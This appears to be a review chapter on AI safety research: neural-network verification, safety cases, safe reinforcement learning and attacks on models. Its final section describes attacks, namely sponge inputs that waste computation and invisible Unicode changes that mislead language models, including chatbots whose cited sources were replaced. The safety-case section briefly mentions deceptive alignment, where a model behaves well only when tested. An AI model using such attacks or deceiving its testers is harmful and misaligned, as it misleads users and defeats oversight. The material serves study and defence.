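Measuring semantic entropy is also slow, because every question requires several answers and many comparisons. Kossen, Gal and others, in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), put the extra computation at five to ten times that of a single answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal numbers during one answer, which avoids most of the extra computation but loses some accuracy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek and colleagues, 2025) used a more traditional approach, applying Bayesian estimation to the clusters themselves. It matched the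 accuracy of the *Nature* method with little more than half as many samples, and gave harder questions more samples than easy ones.

The measured accuracy of such detectors depends partly on how the answers are marked. Janiak and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), found that many studies had marked answers by their overlap in wording with a reference answer, which often disagrees with human judgement. When they used a method closer to human marking, the measured performance of some established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. They also found that simple rules based on answer length could rival much more elaborate methods.

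## What could formal verification prove about a neural network?

A measure of uncertainty can warn people that an answer may be wrong. Formal verification is more ambitious, because it tries to prove that a particular kind of mistake can't happen. Most of the work on neural networks concerned local robustness, a version of Kwiatkowska's decision safety in which a small distance ε sets the region around a picture x. If a network N gives x the label t, it must give every picture in the region the same label:

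argmax N(x′) = t for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here N(x′) is a list of scores, one for each label, and argmax returns the label with the highest score. The distance ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may change at once as long as none changes by more than ε.

Testing can't establish this property because there are too many possible images to try. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could take only three values, there would be about 10³⁷⁴ possible images. A verifier has to cover them all with a single proof.

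Local robustness is a special case of a more general problem, which Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) set out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. The user specifies one condition on the inputs and another on the outputs. The verifier must either prove that every input meeting the first condition gives an output meeting the second, or produce a counterexample. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network should never score a sharp left or right turn as the worst option.

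### Why exact checking is hard

Most of these networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit that applies it is "off" when its input is negative and "on" when its input is positive. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard software can quickly find its largest value over a simple region. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

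Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), at Stanford, proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample to a property exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks, using 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) equals 1 if at least one of A, B and C is true, and 0 if none is. "Not A" is 1 − A. If a puzzle has n clauses of this kind, their values add up to n only when all of them hold. A verifier that could quickly decide, for any such network, whether the output can reach n could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this type, and these puzzles are a standard example of a hard problem.

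That result concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, also called Reluplex, on 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. In principle, each network has 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, but the search could ignore many of the units. Earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex proved, for example, that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

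### Branch and bound

A network with two ReLUs can show how most later verifiers work. Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to work this out from the formula.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes a range of values through the network one step at a time. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5, because it allows for both ReLUs outputting 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

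Splitting the range at x = 0 gives two cases. When x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y ≤ 1. When x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover the whole range, which proves the claim.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure as often as necessary. The verifier computes a bound for a region and discards the region if the bound proves the claim there. It also tests individual inputs and stops if one violates the claim. If the claim had been y ≤ 0.9, for example, testing x = 1 would have disproved it at once. If the bound doesn't prove the claim and no tested input violates it, the verifier splits the region and repeats these steps on each piece.

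A tighter bound can make splitting unnecessary. If the input z to a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In our example l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. Such bounds take longer to compute than intervals, so a verifier's designer must choose between examining a few regions carefully and many regions roughly.

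### Two approaches at Oxford

Kwiatkowska's group began with a different method, exhaustive search. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) allowed only a finite set of small steps away from the original picture and searched through all of them. The method could apply the steps to the numbers in a hidden layer and then map the result back to a picture. To keep the search manageable, the group assumed that features of the picture vary independently, so each feature could be searched separately. If ten features each involve four numbers, and each number can take two values, this reduces the search from 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion, to 10 × 2⁴, or 160.

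The tool, DLV, ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. It took up to several minutes to find an adversarial example for a digit classifier with 600,810 parameters, and between a few seconds and 20 minutes for a classifier of small colour photographs with 1.25 million parameters. It took about 20 minutes to make a traffic-sign network classify a stop sign as a 30 mph speed limit. On the largest network, the 138-million-parameter image classifier VGG16, DLV changed the label of one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 numbers in the second layer. It reported another street sign as safe after checking changes to 20,000 numbers.

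The method was less powerful than these sizes suggest. The second layer of VGG16 holds about 3.2 million numbers, so the "safe" verdict covered changes to well under 1% of them. The guarantee also requires steps so small that the label cannot change undetected between two of them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged that computing such steps was impractical. In their smallest example, a network with two inputs, searching the input with the steps they tried missed a change of label that a search in the first hidden layer then found.

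Huang and colleagues made the fair criticism that Reluplex had handled only 300 ReLUs, while their digit network had 630,016. They doubted that a method that encoded the whole network at once could ever work on networks of practical size.

A second Oxford team, including Philip Torr and Pawan Kumar, tried to make exact methods faster. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex and a rival tool, Planet, were both forms of branch and bound. This let them see which part of each tool was slow. They recomputed the bounds after every split, whereas Planet had kept one approximation throughout. Before splitting an input, they also quickly estimated which split would help most.

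The Oxford researchers tested their methods on 188 ACAS Xu properties, using a single processor core. Their best method settled 98.4% of the properties within an hour each, whereas Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours. It reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. It took longer to examine each region, 1.81 seconds against Reluplex's 0.30, but examined far fewer. Part of the gain may have come from the solvers used for the linear problems, because the Oxford methods used a commercial one and Reluplex used a free one that was potentially slower.

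Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu networks, which have only five, but less well for networks that read digit images, which have 784. For these image networks, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) splits on the ReLUs instead, treating a unit as on in one branch and off in the other. The method scores each undecided ReLU by estimating how much fixing it would improve the bound. A single backward pass produces all the scores, so choosing a split takes little computing.

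They tested this on two digit classifiers, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, allowing an hour for each property. In a preliminary test on easy properties, Reluplex and Planet solved none within 100 seconds. The new method did best overall, although a general-purpose solver was slightly better on the hardest properties of the smaller network. Verification became harder with network size and with larger ε, and properties that were only narrowly true took much longer than those true by a wide margin.

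Bunel and colleagues classed the earlier method of Huang and colleagues as able to disprove a property but not to prove one. This is harsh for a paper with "verification" in its title, but it fits the experiments, where the convincing results were adversarial examples. Both branch-and-bound papers had a DeepMind co-author, Pushmeet Kohli, so they count as joint work under the rule on affiliations, while the paper by Huang and colleagues counts as purely academic.

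### Imperial's verifiers and the competitions

At Imperial, Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti had turned verification into a problem for commercial optimisation software in 2017. Their encoding gives each ReLU a variable δ that must be either 0 or 1. If z is the input and y the output, and M is a number at least as large as z can ever be in either direction, then four linear conditions describe the unit exactly:

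y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ z + M(1 − δ)

The constraints force y to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal z when δ = 1. Bunel and colleagues used essentially the same encoding as a baseline, with slightly tighter limits in place of M.

In 2018 Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues moved from verifying single outputs to verifying agents that act in an environment. This is harder because each action changes what the agent sees next. To check ten steps, a verifier can link ten copies of the network with a description of how the environment responds, so a network with 300 ReLUs becomes a problem with 3,000. But it can then check properties such as "the car stays in its lane for the next ten steps", which is much closer to what most people mean by safety than an unchanging label.

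Two more Imperial tools followed in 2020. Patrick Henriksen and Lomuscio built VeriNet, which combined adaptive refinement of its analysis with a search for adversarial examples. Venus used dependencies between units to rule out cases. In the two-ReLU example, the second unit must be off if the first is on, so a verifier can skip the case where both are on.

The field began an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in 2020. Eight teams took part, and three of their tools were British: VeriNet, Venus and Oxford's Oval. Teams used their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors, and there was no winner. From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented hardware of equal cost. Twelve teams took part that year (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). The table gives the leading places and the British ones, as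 reported by Brix and colleagues.

| Tool | Institution | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia, UCLA | 1st | 1st |
| VeriNet | Imperial | 2nd | 3rd |
| MN-BaB | ETH Zurich | did not enter | 2nd |
| Oval | Oxford | joint 3rd | did not enter |
| ERAN | ETH Zurich, Illinois | joint 3rd | did not enter |
| Venus | Imperial | 7th | did not enter |

British groups were among the best in the world at verifying neural networks, though an American team beat them in both 2021 and 2022. VeriNet was the only leading tool that ran without a graphics processor in 2021, but by 2022 all of the top three used one.

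The rankings are only a rough guide to quality. A tool could earn up to 100 points on each benchmark, so a tool that could read every type of network had an advantage over one that excelled on a few. Teams could also tune their tools for each benchmark, although they had to choose their settings before the organisers released the final tests, according to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*.

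Oxford's branch-and-bound method outlasted its tool in the competition. The top three tools in 2022 all used branch and bound. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the paper behind the runner-up, credits Bunel and colleagues with successfully applying the method to neural networks and showing that splitting ReLUs is far more efficient than splitting inputs when there are many inputs. Branch and bound is still part of α,β-CROWN, which came first again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They list 13 tools, none from Oxford or Imperial. The only British entry, the University of Kent's Bright, came seventh.

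### Why large models are out of reach

The largest network in the competition grew from 855,600 parameters in 2020 to 138 million in 2022, but this growth is little guide to what a verifier can prove. Brix and colleagues still listed verifying networks of the largest size as an unsolved challenge when every part of the input may change. The tools could also fail on some quite small networks if training had done little to keep them smooth. Training networks to be easy to verify helped, but it made them much less accurate on ordinary inputs.

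A proof that holds for exact arithmetic can also fail for the actual software, because computers round their numbers and few if any of the competing tools fully allowed for this. Ladner and colleagues were still revising the competition's rules in 2026 to handle counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding decides whether they count.

The 2026 benchmarks included VGG16 again, along with a vision transformer, which uses the same basic design as language models. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG16. Kimi K2, an open model released in China in 2025, has about a trillion. Ladner and colleagues wrote that neural network verification in general was still an open problem, despite significant recent efforts. Faster computers alone are unlikely to close the gap between the benchmark networks and large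 language models, because the number of regions can double with each additional ReLU that a verifier has to split.

Even with a fast enough verifier, researchers would still have to decide what it should prove about a language model, and the definition of local robustness doesn't carry over well. A small change to a picture rarely changes what it shows, but a small change to a sentence can change the right answer, as when "Can I take these tablets with water?" becomes "Can I take these tablets with whisky?" Two questions can also mean the same thing and have hardly a word in common, so no distance ε on the text separates the changes that should affect the answer from those that shouldn't.

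The output condition is a bigger problem. For a classifier, it is a short list of inequalities requiring the score for "stop sign", for example, to exceed the score for every other label. Nobody knows how to write "gives no dangerous medical advice" as inequalities on a network's outputs. A second network could classify the answers as dangerous or safe, but the proof would then be only as reliable as those classifications.

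The difficulty of specifying correct behaviour predates language models. Huang and colleagues noted that even image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, since the real aim is to match what a person would see. Local robustness is a substitute that can be formally specified, but it applies to one image at a time, so proving it for 10,000 test images proves nothing about the next image from the camera. ACAS Xu is easier to specify because its inputs are physical quantities such as speed and direction, so engineers can describe a whole class of dangerous situations at once.

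Even then, a yes-or-no property may be too crude, because the verifier reports only whether an action is unsafe and not how unsafe it is. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) points out that some forbidden actions are only slightly unsafe while others risk severe harm.

### Guarantees for the whole system

Some researchers think proofs should cover a powerful model's outputs, and that it is a mistake to aim them at the network itself, which can remain a black box. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, adopted this idea in a £59 million programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* argued that existing techniques can't be relied on to make advanced AI safe, and that very little research had gone into quantitative guarantees.

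ARIA listed the original design's three ingredients as formal models of the world, specifications, and certificates that a computer can check. For example, an AI system might design a controller for a power grid. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a requirement that the voltage stay within certain limits. The AI system would supply the controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification in that model. A much simpler program would then check the proof line by line. If the proof was wrong, the engineers would reject the controller, however clever or deceptive the AI system was.

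This approach avoids the problem of size, since nobody has to analyse a trillion parameters. But somebody must still specify what counts as safe, and the guarantee fails if the real power grid behaves differently from the model. ARIA recognised the difficulty of specifying safety, and funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect social values and ethical considerations. The approach looks plausible for a power grid because engineers already have good models of it, but for an assistant that advises millions of people, the model would have to include those people.

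In 2025, the University of Oxford announced that its researchers would lead two projects in the ARIA programme (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*). They were among nine teams across the UK working on mathematical and computational methods for quantitative guarantees.

ARIA has since shifted the programme's efforts away from the second planned technical area and expanded the first, which covers tools for models, specifications and proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann explains that the original thinking has evolved. Early applications are likely to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

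ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are correct. Software suits this approach better than language does, because programmers can often state exactly what a program must never do, such as read another user's memory. One intended use is containing AI agents. Such a proof would concern the software around the agent, so the size of the agent's network wouldn't matter. But it wouldn't rule out harm the agent did through the access it was given.

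## How did researchers try to make robots and learning agents act safely?

Formal verification of a network usually starts after training, but a robot that learns by trial and error can do damage during training. Its designers also have to specify the task first, and that task may take many steps.

### Turning a rule into a reward

Hosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening at Oxford wrote their agents' tasks in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the rule "eventually reach the target and never enter the unsafe zone" becomes

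◇target ∧ □¬unsafe

Engineers usually design rewards by hand, which gets difficult when a task has several steps. Suppose a robot must collect a parcel, take it to a door and never enter the unsafe zone, written in linear temporal logic as ◇(parcel ∧ ◇door) ∧ □¬unsafe. The best move from a square can depend on whether the robot has already collected the parcel, so a policy that looks only at the current square may fail.

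Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) solved this in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by converting the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads labels such as "parcel" or "unsafe". The parcel rule needs four states.

| State | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No parcel yet | "parcel" leads to 1, "unsafe" to 3 |
| 1 | Parcel collected | "door" leads to 2, "unsafe" to 3 |
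| 2 | Parcel delivered | "unsafe" leads to 3 |
| 3 | Rule broken | No way out |

The learning algorithm then works with pairs (s, q), where s is the robot's square and q is the automaton's state. A grid of 1,600 squares becomes 6,400 pairs, and the robot can learn to head for the parcel in state 0 and for the door in state 1, even from the same square. The robot earns a positive reward only for reaching state 2. Breaking the rule carries no separate penalty, but it ends the attempt, because no reward can follow state 3.

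Some tasks never finish, such as patrolling areas A and B. If every visit to A earned a reward, the robot could stay at A and collect it endlessly, a simple case of reward hacking. The method therefore rewards a visit to A once, then only a visit to B, and starts a new round when the robot has visited both.

The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q of the future reward from taking each action a in each situation. After every move it updates the estimate:

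Q(s, q, a) ← Q(s, q, a) + μ[R + γ max Q(s′, q′, a′) − Q(s, q, a)]

Here R is the reward just received, (s′, q′) is the new situation, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The step size μ controls how far each experience shifts the estimate, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

Hasanbeig and colleagues proved that, when the number of situations is finite, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to obey the rule. If no policy can obey it, the algorithm finds one that meets as many of its conditions as possible. The discount complicates this result. With γ = 0.9, a route that always succeeds but takes 20 moves is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 of the reward. A route that succeeds half the time in 10 moves is worth about 0.17, so the agent would choose the riskier one. The fuller proof in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*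 (2019) assumes a suitable discount, and the paper suggests applying one only when the agent collects a reward, which removes the advantage of shorter routes.

The first tests used grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, where the robot's move went as planned 85% of the time and otherwise took it to a random nearby square. The algorithm's estimates of the probability of obeying the rule matched those of PRISM, Kwiatkowska's program, which needs a full model of the environment. In another test, a version of the video game Pacman with more than 80,000 possible situations, the agent had to eat two pieces of food without meeting a ghost. After about 20,000 games it had a stable policy that won in around 25 steps. Ordinary Q-learning, with a reward only for winning, won just a few games by luck.

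The 2019 paper extended the method to continuous positions, such as a drone's, by training a separate neural network for each state of the automaton. The guarantees do not cover this version, because they hold only for a finite number of situations.

### Staying safe while learning

These agents still learned what was unsafe partly by doing unsafe things. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), the same three researchers tried to prevent this with a method they called safe padding. They compared it to how a trainee helicopter pilot lifts off slightly, lands, and then hovers a little longer each time.

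The agent starts with a rough model of how its own actions work, and can read the labels of nearby squares. Before each move, a "pessimistic" part of the program estimates the risk of every action:

risk(a) = 1 − Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

P is the estimated probability that action a leads to square s′. The term u(s′) is the chance of staying safe over the next few steps if the agent then makes the worst possible choices. The program blocks any action whose risk reaches a set threshold. In an unfamiliar place, it allows only the safest action and looks as far ahead as it can. As the agent gains experience there, the program allows more actions and looks fewer steps ahead. An "optimistic" part, ordinary Q-learning, chooses among the permitted actions.

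In a slippery grid where the only route to the target was a bridge between unsafe squares, the agent broke the rule in 36.48% of training episodes without padding. With padding, it never broke the rule during training and learned in 170 episodes instead of 500. In Pacman, padding cut the failure rate during training from 52.69% to 10.77%.

Even the cautious Pacman agent lost more than one game in ten. The Pacman figures are also hard to reconcile, since the paper gives the unpadded agent a 47% success rate over 20,000 episodes but puts its first win at 80,000 episodes. In the grid test, Hasanbeig and colleagues deliberately set the risk threshold close to the true chance of a move going as planned, and the agent's range of vision close to the size of the gap at the bridge. They advised more conservative settings for an unknown environment. The zero violations in that test therefore show that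 the method can work when its designers already know roughly what the dangers are.

### Predicting other drivers at Edinburgh

On a real road, nobody can label unsafe positions in advance, because whether a gap in the traffic is safe depends on what other drivers do next. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, Stefano Albrecht and others at Edinburgh worked on this problem with the self-driving company Five AI. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes their system, IGP2, which infers where each nearby car is going from how it has driven so far.

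For each possible goal, such as an exit from a roundabout, IGP2 makes two plans for the other car. One is the best route to that goal from where the car was first seen, with a score r̂ for qualities such as speed and smoothness. The other follows what the car actually did and then continues as well as possible, with a score r̄. The likelihood of the driving so far, given that goal, is

L = exp(r̄ − r̂)

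If the car's behaviour made sense for the goal, the scores are nearly equal and L is close to 1. Suppose a car slows down and moves to the outside lane of a roundabout. This doesn't lower its score if the goal is to take the next exit, but lowers it by two points if the goal is to carry on. The likelihoods are 1 and e⁻² (about 0.14), respectively. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the exit is now about 88%.

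IGP2 then plans its own route by simulation. In each simulation, it draws a goal and a path for every other car according to these probabilities, tries out a sequence of manoeuvres, and scores the result, with a penalty for a collision. Every second, it runs 30 simulations and picks the manoeuvre that did best.

The researchers ran 100 variations of each of four traffic scenes in a simulator. The table gives the average time in seconds to complete each scene.

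| Method | Lane change | Junction | Roundabout | Merging into a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| IGP2, using only the likeliest goal | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Assumes other cars keep their speed | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Always waits for priority traffic to pass | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

Most of these gains are in efficiency. The evidence on safety comes from a smaller test in which another car slowed as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerated and went straight on. The version that relied only on the most likely goal collided in 2–3% of these runs, while the full version had no collisions. The full version avoided them because it allowed for less likely goals, which also made it sometimes slower in normal traffic.

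IGP2's decisions are also easy to explain. At the junction, an oncoming car slows and stops. Stopping would be irrational if the car were going straight on, so it is probably waiting to turn across the traffic, which gives IGP2's car time to pull out. This explanation describes the actual calculation, because people wrote the list of manoeuvres and the scoring rule. An after-the-fact explanation of a neural network's decision is much less certain to do so. Albrecht and colleagues gave these explanations in a figure caption, and *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) later presented a way to generate explanations from IGP2 automatically.

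The tests were easier than real driving. The simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 used to interpret them, while human drivers do things that aren't on the list. A simulated detector also gave 90% probability to each car's actual manoeuvre. The group followed IGP2 with GOFI, which also reasons about objects hidden from view, and GRIT, which recognises goals with decision trees, sequences of simple tests that a person can read. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022), the researchers evaluated GRIT on four urban scenes from two datasets of vehicle trajectories. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) presents GRIT as a step towards predictions that engineers can verify.

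IGP2 counts as joint work because its authors list affiliations with Five AI as well as Edinburgh and Oxford. The Oxford papers on temporal logic list only academic affiliations.

### Arguing that a component is safe enough

Before a car with a learned component goes on the road, somebody has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The practice formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

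At the University of York, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adapted it to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, and one of its running examples is a camera system that detects pedestrians.

The first stage sets out what the component must do for the whole car to be safe. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify people on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. The second stage turns this into measurable requirements. The component might have to detect a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place them within five pixels of their true position, in any expected lighting and any pose.

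The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A complete set might need pictures taken in sunlight, under cloud and by street lighting. To warn about unbalanced data, Hawkins and colleagues cited a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, because 93.6% of its training data came from men. Developers also keep some data apart for later checks. They train and test the model in the fourth stage, verify it against the requirements in the fifth, and install the component and test it within the whole system in the sixth. Every stage ends with a written argument that links its claims to the evidence. If a stage fails, developers may have to go back to collect more data or rewrite the requirements.

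AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk from the safety analysis of the whole car rather than setting one itself. A detector that just met the 0.93 requirement would still be wrong 7 times in 100, and whether that is tolerable depends on what else could catch the mistake, such as another sensor. Hawkins and colleagues also warned of a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they manage to write down. They thought that when a machine takes over a complex judgement from a person in an open environment, it is very hard to formalise even a credible set of requirements, let alone a complete one.

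The method takes a lot of work even for a narrow task. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to an emergency-braking system for pedestrians and counted 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

AMLAS was mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extended it to reinforcement learning. Its example is a delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Such requirements apply to a whole sequence of actions, so engineers can't check them one decision at a time. A training plan replaces the fixed training dataset, and if the agent learns in a simulator, engineers must also show in the safety case that the simulator is realistic. Imrie and colleagues thought building safety constraints into learning was not enough by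 itself, because it doesn't provide systematic assurance from the first requirement to deployment.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

All these methods require people to describe the environment and define what counts as safe. Hasanbeig's robot needs a label on every dangerous square, IGP2 needs a list of manoeuvres, and AMLAS needs a defined place and purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so applying these methods to one raises the same specification problem as formal verification. Temporal logic could still be useful for AI agents that operate software. For example, "Never send a payment before a person approves it" is easy to write as a rule, and a computer can detect both the payment and the approval.

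Safety cases have spread furthest. David Krueger of Cambridge co-wrote a 2024 paper on justifying the safety of advanced AI, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites. Krueger's paper introduced safety cases by pointing to their use in six British industries, as Feakins and colleagues show. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause harm through cyberattacks. It cites work on safety cases for nuclear plants, aviation and autonomous systems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing assurance method, Assurance 2.0, to judge how much confidence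 such arguments deserve.

At York, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader framework in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The University of York describes it as combining AMLAS with two other methods to support the safe deployment of the most capable models. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote this paper, AMLAS and *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which links the framework directly to the work on robots.

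Feakins, Habli and Morgan nevertheless thought that most researchers on frontier models had borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the method. They argued that a typical safety case for a frontier model comes after development and relies on testers having failed to find dangerous behaviour. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. A proper safety case for a language model would therefore start with choices such as what to leave out of the training data, and would continue until the model was withdrawn. The success of safety cases in older industries is a reason to expect them to work for AI only if developers also adopt techniques from those industries.

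These critics come from the tradition they defend, but their complaint is fair, since AMLAS itself starts well before training. Even if developers followed AMLAS more closely, they would face a problem that doesn't arise with a pedestrian detector. The fifth stage of AMLAS assumes that performance on the verification data predicts performance in use. One hazard that Feakins and colleagues considered was deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its designers' goals. Such a model might behave well because it was being tested, in which case good test results would be weak evidence of safety.

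They also acknowledged that the usual calculation of risk, probability multiplied by severity, fails if a model has even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity seems infinite. They suggested the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a developer to stop when the burden of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. In other industries, established standards and regulations help set safety requirements. Feakins and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI in early 2026, so developers are largely free to choose the requirements their own safety cases must meet.

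## How did they study models that fail under attack or in new conditions?

Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Some British researchers made their tests harder by attacking models, and others did so by moving trained agents into environments they had never seen.

### Small changes with large effects

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, but someone looking for an adversarial example adjusts the input to increase it. If x is a picture, y its correct label and L the loss of a network f, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

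max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Local robustness applies the same limit ε to every pixel, so proving it shows that no such δ can change the label.

A simple linear classifier shows how small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. One photograph scores 1.5. An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every other pixel by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the answer changes. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02, so testing a model on noisy pictures reveals little about how it will perform under attack.

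### Security research at Cambridge

Ross Anderson, Ilia Shumailov, Nicholas Boucher and others at Cambridge approached machine learning as security engineers. Security engineers try to protect a system's availability as well as its accuracy and secrets, but availability had received little attention in machine learning. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for inputs that make a model waste time and energy.

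Such inputs exist because two texts of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are usually common words or pieces of words. A familiar word may be a single token, while a misspelt word may be split into several. A translation model also repeats much of its calculation for every token it produces, so a long output takes a lot of computation.

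In translation from English to German, the worst inputs made a graphics processor use about 28 to 31 times as much energy as natural text did. On two tasks with short, fixed outputs, they never used much more than twice as much. For image classifiers the increase was 1–3%, because these networks do nearly the same calculation for every picture. The group's headline figure of 30 therefore applies mainly to models whose output can grow.

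The researchers also tested Microsoft's commercial translator, without knowing how it worked. Inputs of 50 characters raised its response time from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds. They notified Microsoft and worked with the company to add the attack to MITRE's public catalogue of threats to AI systems. As a defence, they proposed measuring the time or energy that ordinary inputs use and cutting off any request that far exceeds it. That would protect a phone's battery, but a self-driving car can't discard input from its camera, so they advised designing such systems for the worst case. Other researchers have since found ways to build the same weakness into a model during training, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026).

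The group then studied attacks on text. An attacker can change an image's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, but earlier attacks on text had usually left visible traces. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) hid their changes by exploiting the difference between the text people see and the codes computers use to store it. For example, letters from two alphabets can look identical but have different codes, and some codes display nothing. One hidden change could seriously reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could break most models.

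*Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) gave fuller results for five language tasks, using five open models and three commercial ones. All were vulnerable to at least some kinds of hidden change. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With five hidden changes, an attacker could get the answer they wanted up to 80% of the time, compared with about 33% without any changes.

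One defence was to turn the text into a picture and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped three of the four kinds of attack and greatly weakened the fourth, which used look-alike letters. The defence also lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread it.

Boucher later tried the hidden changes on Google's Bard and on Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, one of the most capable models of its time. The two most effective kinds of change replaced nearly all the web sources that the chatbots cited. These later tests make the work relevant to frontier models.

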